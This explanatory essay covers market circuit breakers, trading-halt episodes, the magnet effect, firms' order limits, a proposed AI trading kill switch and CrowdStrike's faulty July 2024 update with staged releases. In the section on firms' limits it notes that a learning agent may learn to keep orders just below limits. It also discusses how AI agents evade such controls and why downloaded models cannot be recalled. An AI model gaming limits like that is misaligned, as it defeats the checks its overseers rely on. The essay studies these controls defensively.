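Restarting can take longer than repairing the fault. On 22 August 2013 an overloaded data feed stopped trading on Nasdaq for about three hours. Engineers fixed the original problem within 30 minutes, and the exchange spent the rest of the time making sure trading could resume in an orderly way.

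### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold first halted the market in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and did so four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

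The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had completed their opening auctions. Programs halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds each time. At the futures exchange in Chicago, people still halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

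The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then became steadier, though no steadier than on other turbulent days that spring. The group consisted of exchanges, with advisers from large trading firms, so the industry was judging its own system. The group also could not observe what would have happened without the halts.

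Hui Chen, an MIT finance professor interviewed by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, found no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the circuit-breaker threshold. He thinks it would probably have been fine without a pause. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that trading costs and volatility rose immediately after reopening, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

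In a flash crash, prices are wrong, and a trading halt gives buyers time to notice. In March 2020 the market fell further after all four halts because investors had real bad news about the economy, which a pause could not change. The further falls do not show that the halts failed.

### More than a thousand halts in one morning

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices plunged at the opening and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The market-wide halt did not trigger because it used an index that included out-of-date prices. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces an SEC staff summary of the events. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. For the others, the official index still used Friday's closing prices. The index showed a fall of 5.2% at worst, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%.

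The price bands, by contrast, triggered 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because market makers buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell it when it trades above. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, explaining that this requires a smoothly functioning market in the underlying shares. When those shares have not opened or are paused, market makers have to guess what the fund is worth.

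Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that a large fund of Nasdaq companies fell just as far below the value of its holdings, although none of those companies is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the funds whose prices normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that moved least closely. They suggest that investors in a hurry to get out of the whole market sold the closely tracking funds first.

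The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Halting a rise makes sense if the rise is an error, but many of these rises were returns to a normal price.

Many halts led to another halt because the restart gave the price band a poor starting point. If nobody trades in the reopening auction, the band starts from the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Suppose a share last traded at $14, and after a pause the only orders are a bid at $5 and an offer at $15. The midpoint is $10, so a 10% band runs from $9 to $11 and blocks a sensible trade at $14. According to the exchanges' figures in a Federal Register notice (2016), 83% of pauses in Nasdaq-listed securities from January to August 2015 ended without a trade in the auction. In about a third of those cases, the security paused again within five minutes.

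Better procedures for restarting trading after a pause seem to make another pause less likely. According to the MWCB Working Group, by March 2020 some exchanges extended a reopening auction when its price would have been too far from the last price, and funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again. The funds on different exchanges may have differed in other ways.

On ordinary days, the bands mostly catch the false prices they were designed for. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that most pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, and that prices then returned to their earlier range. But they found no fall in the number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of errors, after the bands replaced simpler single-stock breakers.

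### The magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the halt.

Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it on. Suppose the market has just reopened at 5% down. An investor sees a 60% chance that it will recover by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance that it will fall by another 2. With no threat of closure, waiting gains the investor an average of

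0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points

so the investor waits. If a further fall closes the market, the investor will also be unable to sell until the next day. Suppose that is as bad as losing another 2 points. Waiting now brings

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 points

and the investor sells at once. If many investors reason this way, their selling makes the fall more likely, which gives everyone else more reason to sell.

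China's two circuit-breaker thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the US, so when the market reopened after the first halt, it was already close to being shut for the day. The Working Group describes the same weakness in the US rules of October 1997. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

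Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how a circuit breaker affects the market before it is triggered, and tested the model on US stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicted. But prices also tend to swing more in falling markets without a breaker, so the breaker's own contribution is hard to isolate.

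Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues and found instead that trading slowed as an interruption approached. The length of the interruptions may explain some of the difference, since being unable to sell for a few minutes costs traders much less than being unable to sell until the next day.

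The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020, arguing that prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence, because the theory concerns the minutes before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls in those minutes were large and seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. Four halts are too few to settle the matter, and three of them came within six minutes of the opening. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe the wider dispute over circuit breakers as unresolved after nearly three decades of research.

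Possible remedies change what triggers a halt. Chen recommends a wide threshold in markets that normally move a lot, such as China's, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a particular price.

### Limits inside the firm

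Trading firms also have their own controls, which can stop a fault before it affects the market. Under the US market-access rule, adopted in 2010, a broker must check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to its customers.

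The European Union has required a kill function since 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately on every trading venue. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The kill function does not reverse completed trades. It would have stopped Knight Capital from adding to its losses through new orders, but the firm would still have held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

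These rules suit a program that suddenly sends enormous or repeated orders, but an agent can do serious harm without sending an order that breaks a limit.

| Fault | Limit it respects | Total harm | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent loses £40,000 every day | £50,000 loss per day | £10 million over 250 trading days | A limit on losses over a longer period |
| An agent builds the same position through two brokers | £20 million per broker | A £40 million position | A total across brokers |
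| Agents at 200 firms sell on the same false report | £20 million per firm | £4 billion of sales in minutes | A measure of the whole market |
| Several agents push a price up together, then sell | Normal size for each order | Losses for the investors who follow the trend | Analysis of orders across firms |

Tighter limits would catch some of these faults but also block ordinary trading. A learning agent that misses profitable trades when its orders are rejected may also learn to keep its orders just below the limit, whether or not they are sensible.

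EU rules also require firms to test a trading algorithm before they first use it and before any substantial update. This requirement assumes that updates are occasional and that somebody decides to make them. If an agent adjusts a trading program's settings every few minutes, the firm has to either decide which of the hundred or so daily changes are substantial or test the range of changes the agent may make.

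### A kill switch for faulty AI

No firm can see when many firms' agents are making the same mistake, so the Bank of England has considered market-wide limits that could work like circuit breakers or kill switches. Breeden raised the idea in June 2026 as a topic for research, not as a proposed rule. Members of parliament had already accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected that description in April and pointed to its testing, Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

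A kill switch that stops only AI trading has to identify which orders come from AI. This is easy when an agent sends the order itself, but harder when the agent wrote the settings of an ordinary trading program or advised a fund manager who placed the order. A switch that stops only orders sent by agents would miss both of these cases, while one that stops every order influenced by AI might stop much of the market. Labels that name the algorithm responsible for an order help only partly, because they don't have to show whether a language model recently rewrote that algorithm.

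The switch could also leave firms with stranded positions. Suppose an agent buys £50 million of shares and is about to sell £50 million of futures to hedge against a fall in the market. If the switch stops it between the two trades, a 5% fall costs the firm £2.5 million. Staff then have to work out what the agent was doing and finish the job by hand, while every other firm in the same situation does the same.

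The largest danger of a switch that stops only AI trading is a sudden loss of liquidity. If AI agents place 6,000 of the 10,000 orders to buy a share, removing them leaves 4,000 to absorb the same human selling, and the price may fall further. In May 2010, automatic pauses at individual trading firms removed buyers like this. The existing market-wide halts avoid this problem because they stop sellers too, and they do not require anyone to work out who is using AI.

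Circuit breakers do not settle when it is safe to restart. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which a burst of mistaken orders lasted for a fixed time. A halt prevented large price swings because that time kept passing while trading was closed. A faulty model, by contrast, will cause the same trouble after a 15-minute halt unless people use the halt to correct the information it relies on or disconnect it. Restarting after such a fault would have to depend on testing the model rather than on waiting a set time.

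### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

Staged releases can act as a brake on changes to a system. A company sends an update to a small share of machines first, waits, and continues only if they still work. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on companies' computers around the world, used staged releases for its software but not for the smaller files that specify what suspicious behaviour the software looks for. This account draws on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*.

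| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases software that supports a new type of detection file |
| 5 March | The new type passes a stress test, and the first file goes to customers |
| 8–24 April | Three more files go out and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 | Two more files go out, one of them faulty |
| 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty file |
| 07:00 | CrowdStrike publishes instructions for repairing machines by hand |
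| 19–25 July | Technicians repair individual machines |

A bug in a checking program let the faulty file through. The file made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. About 8.5 million machines failed in 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was less than 1% of Windows computers, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. They crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction through CrowdStrike's normal update channel. A technician had to start each one in a special mode, delete the file and restart it. Many machines had encrypted disks and also needed their own recovery keys. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work.

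CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run an older version of the main software, so that others would find its faults first. They could not do this with the detection files, which the company sent out quickly to keep up with new kinds of attack. The damage came from one of these files, a small change that did not go through the slow, careful release process used for large ones.

### One per cent for an hour

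Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1% of those 8.5 million machines in the first hour, and the crashes had become apparent within ten minutes. The company would have had 50 minutes to stop the release before the file went to the rest. About 85,000 machines would have failed, and repairing them would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2 million.

A staged release works only if it stops by default. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file. If the release had moved to the next stage automatically after an hour, and CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to respond, the file would have spread for another 18 minutes. At the actual incident's average rate, it would have crashed about 2 million machines. A program that stops the release when machines stop reporting, or a rule that somebody must approve the next stage, would prevent that.

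A one-hour stage also misses faults that take three hours to appear, and may miss rare ones. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, the first stage produces eight or nine crashes among 85,000 machines, which could easily be mistaken for unrelated failures. The full release then produces 850. The machines in the first 1% also have to resemble the rest. A company that tests updates only on its own office computers will not learn how those updates behave on a hospital's old equipment.

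The delay leaves the other 99% of machines without the update for an hour. If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the update has a fault the first stage would reveal is greater than the chance that an attacker breaks into a given machine during that hour. An urgent patch during a mass attack may justify skipping the delay. The July file was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done very little harm.

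CrowdStrike promised to release detection files in stages and give customers more control over them. By early August it had added further release stages and checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

Staged release relies on a system changing only when somebody releases a change. An agent that adapts as it works can change its behaviour on every machine without a release. Its developers could still slow the spread of what it learns, for example by letting 1% of agents use a new entry in a shared memory for an hour before the rest can read it. This would also delay useful discoveries, such as a warning that a website is fraudulent.

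### Where nobody can stop everyone

CrowdStrike could withdraw its own file, and an exchange can close its own market, but no operator can shut down everything connected to the internet. Owners can disconnect their own machines, but an attacker's programs keep running on computers whose owners do not know about them or will not cooperate. An AI company can cut off a customer who uses a model on its servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Breeden said that such open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. A kill switch at the AI company could therefore stop a particular attacker today, but attackers could soon get the same ability from an open model.

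A trading halt stops buyers and sellers alike, but if defenders of a computer network switch off their automated tools to investigate a fault, the attackers keep working. Attackers might also cause the pause themselves. For example, if security software isolates any machine that shows signs of infection, someone who can fake those signs can disconnect a hospital's main server without breaking into it.

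In war, the two sides would have to agree to stop. In the March 2020 market halts, exchange officials were on a conference call before the market reached the threshold. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, serves a similar purpose, but it works only as fast as leaders can converse.

Each side can limit its own weapons without the other's agreement, and this could end an accidental chain reaction before leaders have had time to confer. If each system may fire only three times before a person has to authorise more, the exchange stops after six shots at most. But it would be dangerous to rely on such a limited defence against a real attack, because an enemy that knew the limit could send a fourth missile.
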